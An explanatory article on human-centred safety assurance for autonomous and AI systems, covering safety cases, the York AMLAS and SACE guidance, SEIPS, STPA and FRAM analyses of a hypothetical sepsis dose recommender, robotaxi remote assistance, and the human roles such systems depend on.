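# Human-centred safety assurance for autonomous systems: operators, users and organisations

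## Autonomous systems, safety cases and the people around them

Safety assurance means showing, with argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers did this for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants long before driverless taxis existed. A human-centred approach applies it to the whole work system, meaning the people, tasks, tools, surroundings and organisation that together produce an outcome. The developer of an autonomous system or AI tool is often a different organisation from the deployer that puts it to use, so evidence the developer gathers in a laboratory must also be valid in the deployer's wards, streets or control rooms.

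### Autonomous systems and the people who remain

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomous systems as those with the capability to "take decisions free from direct human control". Systems that meet this definition can still need a good deal of human work. One example in the guidance is an office delivery robot that finds its own way but cannot load or unload parcels, so its safety depends partly on the person who loads it.

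Driverless taxis still depend on human staff. By Waymo's own count in *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. They give information or advice to a car that goes on driving itself, and the driving software can reject their suggestions. However, after an inquiry into seven companies, Senator Markey's office cited a federal investigation that casts doubt on whether such software always ignores dangerous advice. The 70 include an event response team, which deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions. Other staff have to go out to the street. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco road and blocked it for a couple of hours until employees moved them by hand (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023, in *Proceedings of the 3rd International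 Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*).

In a hospital, a person may still make the decision. The AI Clinician is a research system for intensive care patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 patients. For each four-hour block, it sorts the patient into one of 750 states and suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A physician can follow or ignore the suggestion. Under the York definition, this is at most a borderline case of an autonomous system, but the safety questions are similar enough that Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, assessed it with methods borrowed from autonomous systems.

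Shipping offers a third arrangement, in which the crew may be ashore. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The code, which is voluntary, took effect on 1 July. It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). Staff in a remote operations centre may supervise or control such a ship, but under the code the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, on board or not (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The ship classification society DNV writes in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* that the code extends regulation from the vessel to a wider system of ship, remote centre, digital link and people.

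These three are not unusual. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, compared eleven case studies, from drones that inspect mines to a hospital triage robot, and found a human role in every one. For a spacecraft that grabs debris, that role was mainly the engineers'.

### Hazard, risk and acceptable safety

A hazard, in the engineering vocabulary of Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), is a "potential source of harm". Risk, according to the companion entry, Electropedia's *risk* (2013), combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. Engineers often treat the combination as a product:

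risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, gives the example of a driving system that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. The misreading is the hazard. The size of the risk depends on factors such as how often fog and such signs coincide, how fast the car is going, and whether anyone in it is watching the road and ready to brake. So the risk estimate already depends on human behaviour, whether or not the analyst has written this down.

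Since complex technology is rarely free of all risk, Habli defines AI safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk of harm caused by the use of AI. The difficulty is then deciding which risks are unacceptable. Habli argues that this is a social judgement, that those making it have to ask "to whom?" and "given what else?", and that the people who bear the risk should take part.

A popular shortcut is to require an autonomous system to be at least as safe as the human-operated one it replaces. Thieme and colleagues' workshop raised two objections. The first was that autonomous cars had not driven enough miles for a fair statistical comparison. This was reasonable in 2022 but is much weaker now that a single fleet covers over four million miles a week. The second objection, which remains stronger, was that there is no standard human to compare with, because drivers differ by age, experience and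 country. Hawkins and colleagues leave the question open and take an agreed definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input to their method.

It is also not always obvious which behaviour is safe. In September 2022 a robotaxi halted on San Francisco's streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes until an employee moved it. Nobody was hurt, but as Thieme and colleagues point out, stopping is not always the safest response to a failure, and a blocked road elsewhere could keep someone from reaching a hospital.

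### Operating context

Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, argue that engineers can demonstrate safety only within a defined context. Whether it is safe for a car to stop, for example, depends on where it stops. They divide the context into three linked parts: what the system can do by itself, the surroundings it has to deal with, and the scenarios it will meet while doing its tasks. If an airport shuttle's front lidar (a laser distance sensor) fails, nobody can judge how dangerous the failure is without knowing which junctions and pedestrian crossings the shuttle must negotiate, and in what weather.

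Much of the work of describing the surroundings and conditions in which a system may operate is choosing the right level of detail. For an office robot, listing "doors" is not enough, because lidar may fail to detect a translucent one. For a shuttle in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues would separate children from adults. In driving, the permitted surroundings and conditions are usually called the operational design domain.

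Osborne and Hawkins also explain why autonomy makes this harder. In a conventional system, designers trust a human to notice the unexpected and respond sensibly. Where they cannot rely on that human, they have to anticipate far more. Habli defines the operating context more broadly still, to include doctors' capacity to detect bias in an AI diagnosis and a deployer's temptation to use technology to make up for staff shortages. This would make staffing part of the operating context, along with physical conditions such as fog.

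### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for autonomous systems is the J3016 standard from the standards body SAE International, which grades driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (everywhere a human could drive). The middle levels cause most of the problems. At level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, such as a traffic jam, but a person in the vehicle, called the fallback user, must take over when the system signals them to. At level 4, the system also drives under set conditions, but if it leaves those conditions it must reach a safe stop without human help.

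An automation level therefore describes a division of labour without showing that people can do their share. The label "level 3" doesn't specify how many seconds the driver will get to respond to a takeover request, what the driver is likely to be doing when it comes, or whether anyone has explained the car's limits. The motoring federation FIA similarly distinguishes, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, between showing that a vehicle can perform the driving task and ensuring that an everyday driver will know how to operate it.

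Higher levels can even make the remaining work more difficult. According to Thieme and colleagues, an operator may have fewer tasks, but each demands more attention and matters more for safety. They cite the first recorded pedestrian death involving a car with an automated driving system, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to predict her path and did not slow down. The design relied on the person in the driver's seat to step in, but that person was looking at a phone. Osborne and Hawkins object that the levels are too coarse to specify what a particular system does, which is detail a safety analysis needs.

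### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Standards and regulations already require safety cases in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, 2025). On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems in cars. It is also based on a safety case, together with a safety management system, the organisation's standing processes for finding, reducing and tracking risks (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have those processes audited over the system's full life cycle (UN News, 2026).

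Every safety case has claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The argument is easy to lose in a long document, so many engineers draw it using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC)'s *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation's elements. The table applies them to a hypothetical hospital that wants to use a dose recommender like the AI Clinician.

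| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (rectangle) | A claim | The recommender is acceptably safe as a source of dosing advice in this unit |
| Context | The scope within which the claim applies | Adults with sepsis in intensive care; a physician decides every dose |
| Strategy (parallelogram) | How smaller claims support the larger one | Argue separately over each known way of dangerously under- or overdosing |
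| Assumption (oval marked "A") | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | Physicians will notice and reject any dangerous advice that remains |
| Supporting goal (rectangle) | A smaller claim | For patients with low blood pressure, the model suggests withholding treatment less often than clinicians have done |
| Solution (circle) | A reference to evidence | A comparison on past patient records |

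Lines with solid arrowheads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads attach context and assumptions. Loops are not allowed, because a claim in a loop would support itself.

Festor, Jia and colleagues have produced the evidence described in the bottom row. They defined four dangerous decisions, one of which was to give no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. Clinicians made that choice at 53.7% of the 29,089 moments in the database when a patient's pressure was low, and the model made it less often. After the researchers retrained the model with a penalty for dangerous choices, it made one of the four at 18,929 of 984,269 decision points, 12% fewer than the clinicians' 21,489.

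This evidence is useful but limited. Medicine has no agreed threshold for low blood pressure, and some clinicians may have tolerated a low reading in a patient who was otherwise fairly well. More important for the hypothetical hospital, old records can show what the model would have advised but not what a physician would have done with the advice. That part of the argument rests entirely on the assumption. If the assumption is false, the top claim can be false even when every test result is true. SCSC states that the notation documents an argument and does not establish its truth. In a case like this one, the notation helps a sceptical reader find the weak point quickly and ask for the assumption to become a goal with its own evidence.

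### What AMLAS and SACE cover

Two guidance documents from the University of York set out how to build such arguments for autonomous systems. The older, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), deals with a single machine-learning component, such as the part of a car's software that recognises road signs. Developers first set the scope, which covers the system, the component's role in it, the environment and the hazards. Next they translate the system's safety requirements into requirements on the component, so that "do not enter a junction at speed" might become a limit on missed stop signs. The next three stages cover the model's data, training and verification. In the last stage, developers check that the component still meets its requirements inside the real system. AMLAS was designed more for conventional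 models, such as image classifiers, than for large language models.

SACE covers the whole autonomous system and leaves learned components to AMLAS. Its first version dates from 2022 and the current one from July 2026. Its eight stages start with the operating context and hazardous scenarios, then address safety requirements, design and possible failures. They also address the system's behaviour outside its intended context, where a human operator may take control. Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to define clearly which responsibilities fall to humans and which to the system.

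The top claim in SACE's model argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but all the activities SACE describes take place before deployment. Managing safety in operation is outside its scope, so a deployer who follows both documents carefully will still need other evidence about the people who run the system and how they run it.

### The same technology in different organisations

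That missing evidence can be decisive in judging whether a system is safe. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) mentions a kidney-injury alert that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes in real use. The 2022 AI Clinician paper describes the alert's harm more cautiously, as possible in some contexts.

Sepsis alerts have an equally mixed record. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when the alert went unaddressed. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients who differed in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole gap. Still, an alert is unlikely to help a patient if nobody has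 time to respond to it.

An experiment by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues suggests how much safety can depend on staffing. The researchers wrote treatment advice, some of it dangerous, and presented it as an AI's to 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward. Junior physicians said they would stop 79% of the dangerous recommendations. Including cases in which they asked for a senior opinion, the figure was 94%. These numbers are rough because they come from a few dozen trials. A hospital that always has a senior doctor within reach can hope for something near the higher figure. If another hospital buys the same recommender because it is short of senior doctors, its junior physicians may have no one to ask, even though the software and its test results are the same.

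## What a human-centred approach to assurance requires

If the same dose recommender can be acceptably safe in one hospital and not in another, a safety case has to cover more than the recommender. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) say in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* that developers and deployers need to demonstrate that the interactions among the elements of the work system make its overall performance acceptably safe. Human-centred assurance is the work of demonstrating this. The elements include the AI, the staff, their workload, the equipment they already have and the rules they work under.

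This definition is demanding because each element can pass its own test while the system as a whole fails. An accurate model, a clear screen and a competent physician will not produce safe treatment if the model relies on a chart that busy nurses update an hour late.

### Other meanings of "human-centred"

"Human-centred" also has several looser meanings. In *Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods*, Bevilacqua, Bailoni and colleagues describe human-centred AI as a discipline that aims to enhance human abilities instead of replacing them. They screened 1,027 publications and found 14 that met their criteria. Of these, six adopted trustworthiness as a design principle and four adopted explainability, but only two adopted safety. Preston and colleagues warn that developers may think an algorithm is human-centred simply because it serves some perceived human need.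 A developer who wants to help clinicians may still know very little about how a ward runs at night.

Usability testing is closer to a human-centred approach, but narrower. It can show that physicians understand a screen and find it easy to use. If the test takes place in a quiet room with one simulated patient, it provides little evidence about a physician who is covering two units and has not slept. Usability results belong in a human-centred safety case as evidence about only the interaction between a person and a tool.

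Assurance also requires finding out how people will behave around a system, such as when a robot is in their way, because consulting stakeholders mostly reveals what they want and expect. A maritime project called ALADDIN brought together a panel to discuss explanations, data and teamwork between people and AI. Another project, on robots for assisted living, surveyed medical staff, caregivers and potential users about their needs. Preston and colleagues welcome such consultation, and recommend a "people map" of everyone with a stake in the system so that developers leave nobody out.

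### The review of 22 projects

ALADDIN and the assisted-living project are among 22 demonstrator projects that Preston and colleagues reviewed. All were part of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York. Seven dealt with health and social care, four with road vehicles and three with shipping. The rest covered manufacturing, aviation, mining, space, farming and quarrying. The reviewers looked for places where a project had taken a human-centred approach, then judged in hindsight where one could have added something.

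They concluded that only one project, ASSIST, had applied a method for understanding the wider work system. The project concerned an AI tool that helps ambulance call handlers recognise a cardiac arrest over the telephone. According to the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, call handlers miss at least 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and each minute of delay cuts the chance of survival by 10%. Copenhagen's ambulance service had already piloted the tool. Before adapting it for Wales, the researchers observed and interviewed staff, then used the findings to set safety requirements for the whole clinical system in which call handlers would use it.

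SafeSCAD, a driving project whose team also used the word "human-centred", offers a contrast. In *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues describe its central product, a neural network called DeepTake that predicts whether a fallback user will respond to a takeover request, how long the response will take and how good it will be. Its inputs are the driver's biometric signals, a survey completed before the drive, vehicle data and whatever else the driver is doing. In the team's test scenario, the driver must swerve around an obstacle, and a good takeover means moving 3.5 to 7 metres sideways, or about one lane. If the network predicts a slow or poor response, the car can warn the driver to pay less attention to the other activity.

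Although this research is about people and users took part in the evaluation, Preston and colleagues decline to call it human-centred in their sense because it deals only with the interaction between driver and car. A study of the work system would also examine, for instance, whether the owner lent the car to someone who had never heard of takeover requests.

The AI Clinician, the sepsis recommender, was also among the 22. Its team followed AMLAS, York's guidance for machine-learning components, and Preston and colleagues think several of the stages could have covered the wider clinical setting. They make a similar comment about a fruit-picking robot, whose developers had listed hazards and scored their severity, though it was unclear whether they had considered the full system.

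The finding that only one project studied its work system calls for some caution. Preston and colleagues explain their method in a few sentences and give no scoring criteria. They say that a medication project called SAM "focused on the clinical system rather than the technology itself", so it may also qualify. They also credit a driving project, TIGARS, with two methods of safety analysis that can cover a whole work system. The count of one may depend on a distinction between describing a work system and analysing its safety, but they don't define that distinction. Two of the three reviewers had also helped to write the plan for the one project they counted (Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli, 2022, *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*).

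The review's broader finding that such work was uncommon is probably right. However, the review does not compare outcomes, so it cannot show that any of the other systems were less safe as a result.

### A framework still in preparation

Preston and colleagues proposed to turn these observations into a human-centred assurance framework that would specify the processes and evidence developers need. They planned to draft initial requirements from the review and a wider survey of the literature, then refine them through focus groups and consensus work. The framework was meant to fit with AMLAS and with SACE, the York guidance for whole autonomous systems.

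The framework does not seem to have appeared yet. In University of York's *Staff spotlight* (2025), published that August, Preston said the team was still working on it. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which succeeded the original programme, had not announced it on its blog by 3 July 2026. Outside York, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij's *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (2026) offers a way to assess AI-based work systems at successive stages of design, including the readiness of both people and technology. For now, a developer who wants to follow the York approach has to assemble it from existing methods.

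### SEIPS: a model of the work system

ASSIST used the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model, which Pascale Carayon and colleagues developed in the United States for healthcare. NHS England's *SEIPS quick reference guide and work system explorer* (2022) explains that a work system shapes processes, meaning the work that people do, and that these processes shape outcomes. People constantly adapt the work system and its processes, so any description of them needs updating.

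The work system has six elements. The table's descriptions of people, tasks and organisation follow *Opportunities for Outpatient Pharmacy Services for Patients with Cystic Fibrosis*, a study that used the model. The questions are examples for a hospital that plans to use a sepsis recommender.

| Element | What it covers | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| People | Staff, patients and families, with traits such as age and expertise | Who will read the advice at 3 a.m., and how much sepsis has that person treated? |
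| Tasks | Specific actions, and how difficult, varied or ambiguous they are | What else is the physician doing when a new suggestion arrives? |
| Tools and technology | The AI and all the other equipment | Does the recommender read the drug pumps directly, or a chart that nurses fill in? |
| Organisation | The structures people create to arrange time, space, resources and activity | Is a senior physician always within reach? |
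| Internal environment | Layout, lighting, noise and temperature | Can the physician see the patient's monitor while reading the advice? |
| External environment | Conditions outside the organisation, such as regulation | Does the advice ever conflict with national guidelines? |

*Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics* explains that the outcomes include effects on staff as well as patients. A later version, SEIPS 3.0, also follows the patient from one setting to the next, and *Toward Safer Diagnoses* connects this with the risks at transitions. A sepsis patient may move from an emergency department to intensive care within hours, and only one of those units may have the recommender.

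NHS England's guide to SEIPS puts people at the centre of the model, on the principle that design should support them, not replace them or compensate for them. This principle suits a hospital ward better than a driverless taxi, which is designed to replace a driver. The guide's other main advice is to look for interactions between elements instead of a single chain of cause and effect, and this applies more easily to autonomous systems. However, SEIPS only helps analysts decide where to look, so two teams could fill in the same six headings for the same ward and disagree about which interactions are dangerous.

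### Work as imagined and work as done

The answers to such questions also depend on whom the analyst asks. Human-factors specialists distinguish work as imagined, which is what procedures, managers and designers describe, from work as done, which is what people actually do. The two differ partly because no procedure anticipates everything, and partly because people work around missing equipment or a lack of time.

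*Mapping safe maritime pilotage* (Preston, 2026) describes a study that had to deal with this gap. A maritime pilot boards a ship and directs its navigation through difficult local waters. The study examines what might happen if pilots directed ships remotely, using the ship's sensors and cameras. The team first analysed written documents about pilotage with a work-system model, then checked the result with working pilots.

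The documents showed that radar and electronic charts help the pilot direct the ship. The discussions also revealed that the type and layout of this equipment vary between bridges, which can cause difficulties. Pilots and bridge crews exchange information throughout the passage, beginning with a structured briefing, and language barriers can slow this down. A designer who had read only the documents might well assume that bridges are standardised and that pilots and crews communicate easily. Interviews are also limited, because people may describe their work differently from how they do it. The team was still adding to its model when Preston wrote.

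Undocumented activities may also contribute to safety. Sujan points out that a nurse who checks an infusion pump also finds out how the patient feels. The procedure may mention only the pump. If a hospital automates the pump and drops the visit, it may lose a chance to notice that the patient has become confused.

The gap matters for assurance because developers build assumptions about human work into the safety case. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) write in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* that poorly judged assumptions about how people will interact with a system often lead to breakdowns. They argue that assurance should continue throughout the system's life, because a safety case made at the design stage may no longer hold in operation.

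### STPA: finding unsafe control

Analysts must still derive hazards and requirements from the description of the work. Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen without any component breaking, because a controller did the wrong thing, or the right thing at the wrong time. The controller may be a person, software or an organisation. Each acts on a model of the process it controls, and when that model is wrong, an action that seems sensible can be dangerous.

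Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, including the control actions passed down and the feedback returned. For each control action, they ask how it could cause a hazard, and then look for scenarios in which it would do so.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a recommender like the AI Clinician. This example is invented, and a real analysis would involve the unit's own clinicians and have many more entries. The loss is death or avoidable injury to a patient. The hazard is that a patient receives a dose of fluid or vasopressor that is dangerously wrong for their current condition.

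In the control loop, a physician orders a dose, a nurse sets the pump, and the patient's blood pressure responds. The physician sees the response on the bedside monitor. Blood pressure readings, blood results and pump settings also go into the electronic record, some of them typed in by hand. The recommender calculates a suggested dose from the record and shows it to the physician, which closes the loop. Above this loop, hospital managers decide how many staff are on duty and learn how the unit is doing from incident reports.

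STPA asks about four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For the physician's order to change the vasopressor dose, they might look like this:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided when needed | The physician gives no vasopressor, as suggested, although the patient's pressure is dangerously low |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | The physician raises the dose, as suggested, although the pressure has already recovered |
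| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pressure drops just after one suggestion, and the physician waits hours for the next before acting |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The physician stops the drug when the suggested dose falls to zero, before the patient can do without it |

Festor and colleagues' comparison used old patient records to count dangerous doses. This method can reveal cases like the missing vasopressor, but not a physician waiting for the next suggestion, because the clinicians in those records weren't receiving suggestions.

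The analysts now need causal scenarios that explain, for example, why a physician might raise the dose after the pressure has recovered. In one scenario, a nurse increases the drug at the pump during an emergency and plans to update the record later. The pressure recovers, but the recommender still uses the old dose and pressure, so it suggests an increase. The physician, who has just arrived from another patient, sees a number on the screen but no sign that the data behind it are 50 minutes old. The software has calculated correctly from its inputs, and the nurse was right to attend to the patient first.

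This scenario leads to requirements for the interface and procedure. The screen must show the age of the readings and doses behind each suggestion, and must withhold the suggestion when they are older than the unit's limit. Ideally, the pumps would send their settings directly to the record. The physician must also check the current pump rate and blood pressure at the bedside before changing a dose.

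In the second scenario, the patient receives no vasopressor. One junior physician is looking after the whole unit at night, and the recommender suggests withholding the drug. The physician has doubts, but the senior colleague on call is in an operating theatre and does not answer. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even against other evidence, may lead the physician to accept the recommendation. Under this hospital's night rota, the physician cannot get the senior opinion that juniors in Festor and colleagues' simulated ward could ask for.

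The most important requirement here is that a senior physician with no other fixed duty must be able to respond within a stated number of minutes whenever the recommender is in use. If the hospital cannot provide one, it switches the recommender off for the shift. The procedure must also specify what the junior physician should do while waiting, for example follow the unit's ordinary sepsis protocol. The interface should display a warning if the suggested dose is zero while the patient's blood pressure is below the unit's limit.

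An inspector can check all of these requirements, but could hardly check a general assumption that physicians will notice bad advice. However, STPA does not provide probabilities, so it can show that a late chart might lead to an overdose but not how often charts are late. The analysts would also probably have missed the first scenario if they had relied on a written procedure that says nurses record every change immediately.

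### FRAM: following everyday variation

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which starts from ordinary work instead of a list of hazards. Analysts divide the work into functions, which are things that somebody or something does, and describe six aspects of each. For the function "review the suggested dose", the input is a new suggestion and the output is an order. The precondition is an up-to-date record, the resource is a physician with a few free minutes, the control is the unit's protocol, and the time aspect is how soon the order has to follow. The output of one function can be the input, precondition or resource of another, and these links make up the model.

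The analysts then ask how each function varies on a normal day, and how the variations combine. The record may run 20 minutes behind, or the ward round may take longer than planned, and either alone is usually harmless. If both happen on the same day, the physician could be reviewing an old suggestion based on even older data, with no single failure to report. FRAM can also reveal the adjustments that keep things safe, such as a nurse telling the physician about every pump change in person because the record is slow. Moving the physician's workstation to another floor would then remove an undocumented safeguard.

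de Vries (2017), in *Work as done?*, used FRAM to study the daily practice of ship pilots and of the operators ashore who monitor traffic. A chapter from 2021, listed by the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, applies it to variation and trade-offs in an intensive care unit. Of the 22 York projects, TIGARS used both STPA and FRAM to develop requirements for its vehicle, while the quarrying project and one on collaborative factory robots used STPA. STPA probably leads more directly to requirements, because every unsafe control action suggests a rule to prevent it. FRAM is better suited to discovering how work succeeds now, before a new system disturbs it.

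### Eight principles for healthcare AI

Both methods depend on the analysts' imagination, so a list of known problem areas is useful as a check. The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF) published one for healthcare. CIEHF's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* (2021) sets out eight principles, which amount to these topics:

- **Situation awareness:** whether staff still know what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next.
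- **Workload:** whether the tool reduces work, adds to it or moves it to somebody else.
- **Automation bias:** whether staff follow the output against other evidence.
- **Explanation and trust:** whether staff can tell when the output deserves reliance.
- **Human–AI teaming:** whether people and AI work towards shared goals. University of York's *Safer AI in healthcare* lists shared mental models, mutual trust and confirmed communication as supports for this.
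- **Training:** whether staff have learned what the tool can and cannot do.
- **Relationships between staff and patients:** whether the tool changes the contact between them.
- **Ethical issues:** whether its use is fair and respects the people it affects.

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Human Factors in the Design and Use of AI in Healthcare (HF/AI)* reports that staff from regulatory bodies helped identify what the guidance needed to cover. The paper also influenced BS 30440, a British standard for validating healthcare AI that addresses matters including training, explanation and over-reliance.

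The principles are too general to serve as requirements, but analysts can use them to find gaps in an analysis. In the sepsis example, one remedy was to connect the pumps directly to the record. An analyst considering "relationships between staff and patients" would have to ask what else the nurse did at the bedside while copying down the settings. The connection may still be worth having, but the unit would then need another reason for nurses to visit regularly.

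### The argument for the approach

Preston and colleagues do not set out their case as a formal argument. It can be reconstructed roughly as follows:

1. Whether an autonomous system leads to harm depends on the surrounding work system as well as on the technology.
2. Introducing the technology changes how the other elements of the work system interact, sometimes in ways that nobody planned.
3. Tests of the technology alone cannot reveal some of the hazards that result.
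4. Analysts can find a useful share of these hazards before deployment by studying the work and its interactions.
5. A claim of acceptable safety is unjustified if it leaves out serious hazards that its authors could reasonably have found.

It follows that a safety case for an autonomous system needs evidence about interactions in the work system.

The claim that safety depends on the surrounding work system is well supported. One example is the kidney-injury alert that performed well on past data but then worsened outcomes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Propose Framework for AI Use in Health Care* describes a separate group of researchers who reached a similar view and treat an AI tool as part of an ensemble of knowledge, practices and procedures. One of them, the bioethicist Melissa McCradden, said in Medical Xpress' *New framework for using AI in health care considers medical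 knowledge* (2023) that "only a small majority" of models evaluated in clinical trials had shown a net benefit. This is consistent with the claim, but some of those models may simply have been poor.

The same ambiguity affects one of Preston and colleagues' examples. They cite a study in which an AI tool classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians on images similar to its training data, but did significantly worse on other images. This shows that laboratory accuracy can mislead, but a developer could have caught the problem by testing on a broader set of images, without studying the clinic. The late chart in the sepsis example better supports the claim that technical tests miss some hazards, because the fault arises from how the nurse, the record and the software interact.

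The weakest premise is that analysts can find enough of these hazards in advance. Preston and colleagues name projects that used suitable methods and others that might have benefited from them, but this does not show that the methods work. A fairer test would have several teams analyse the same system, with only some of them studying the work system, and later compare the hazards each team listed with the incidents in service.

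#### Is it too vague?

Critics could reasonably object that nobody can measure whether "the interactions are acceptably safe". Bevilacqua and colleagues found the principles of human-centred AI in general "often vague and difficult to implement", and SafeSCAD shows that competent researchers can use the same term to mean something else. The objection is strong while York's framework remains unpublished, because there is no agreed standard for how much study of a work system is enough. It is weaker when applied to the methods. A requirement that a senior physician respond within ten minutes is about as precise as a limit on missed stop signs, and an auditor can check it against the rota.

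#### Is it too costly?

Interviews, observation and workshops take time from people who have little to spare. Some of the work also has to be redone at every site. *No one size fits all*, a study of hospital patients' mobility, draws on SEIPS to recommend that planners map each site's strengths and limitations before they introduce a practice. A company that sells to a hundred hospitals could not repeat the full ASSIST exercise at each one.

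Each hospital may not need to repeat the whole analysis. The developer can draw up the basic control structure and unsafe control actions once, and each hospital can check the parts that vary, such as night staffing and how quickly the record receives data. The effort can also vary with the stakes, so that a tool for scheduling meetings gets much less analysis than one for dosing vasopressors. Supporters add, plausibly, that problems are cheaper to fix at the design stage. But Preston and colleagues provide no figures for either the cost or the savings, so the objection remains partly open.

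#### Is it unnecessary once the technology is good enough?

This objection is partly right, because better technology can remove some interactions. A car that always reaches a safe stop by itself needs no fallback user, so there is no danger of a slow takeover. A more capable recommender might detect that the record disagrees with the bedside monitor and withhold its recommendation.

Even then, somebody has to discover that late charting is a problem and give the recommender access to the monitor. In the York interview, Preston describes how an impressive AI tool can fail if it cannot draw data from the electronic health record, because clinicians would have to enter the data by hand and might stop using the tool. The remedy, which Preston calls organisational readiness, is for the hospital to have the infrastructure, processes and skills in place beforehand, since a more accurate model would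 not make up for their absence.

Clinical tools also show little sign of having reached the point where this objection would apply. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a human-factors centre at the American hospital group MedStar Health, called the number of errors and potential safety issues with new AI technologies "staggering". This is one expert's impression rather than an error rate. But even if the number were much lower, what counts as "good enough" would still depend partly on who checks the advice.

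## The roles people play, from driver to remote assistant

Autonomous systems leave people several jobs besides checking advice. Someone may have to watch the road while software steers, respond to a query from a car in another state, or realign a camera before the car goes out. A safety case often relies on several such people at once. For each, it should establish that they have the information the task requires, the time and authority to act on it, the competence to choose well, and enough spare attention to notice when they need to act.

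### Nine roles

| Role | What the person does | What the role depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Watches the road while the car steers and controls its speed, and corrects it when necessary | Attention that stays on the road when the car rarely needs correcting |
| Fallback user | Does something else until the car signals, then takes over driving | Enough seconds to understand the traffic |
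| Safety driver | Watches unfinished software in a test vehicle and intervenes when it goes wrong | Attention, and knowledge of the software's known faults |
| Remote assistant | Sends information or advice to a vehicle that goes on driving itself | A clear view of the scene and a clear question |
| Remote driver | Steers, brakes or accelerates a vehicle from elsewhere | A fast and stable link |
| Supervisor of several ships or vehicles | Watches them from a control room and decides which one needs help | Attention left for the others when one is in trouble |
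| Clinician acting on advice | Decides on treatment after seeing a system's output | Information that does not come from the system |
| Passenger | Rides, gets out and closes the door | Being awake, able and willing to do these things |
| Maintainer | Repairs, cleans, calibrates and updates the system | Correct instructions, and time to test the work |

The supervising driver, fallback user and safety driver are easy to confuse because they may all sit in the same seat. A supervising driver, whose car is at SAE level 2, has a clear view, a licence and full control of the pedals, but is most likely to lack attention, because the car leaves the driver so little to do. Product names can make this worse. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) notes that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" still requires constant human supervision.

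A fallback user may look away from the road. When the car signals them to take over, they have the authority to drive but may not know what is in the next lane. The same person can also alternate between fallback user and supervising driver within one trip. If a car offers level 3 in traffic jams and level 2 elsewhere, someone who was free to read in the jam must watch the road when it clears, and has to know that the level has changed.

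A safety driver works for the company testing the vehicle. Safety drivers cannot wait for a signal to take over, because the software may not detect its own fault. The person behind the wheel in the Tempe crash was a safety driver. Safety drivers need to know which faults engineers have already found in the current version, and they need the authority to take over early without being reprimanded for spoiling the test.

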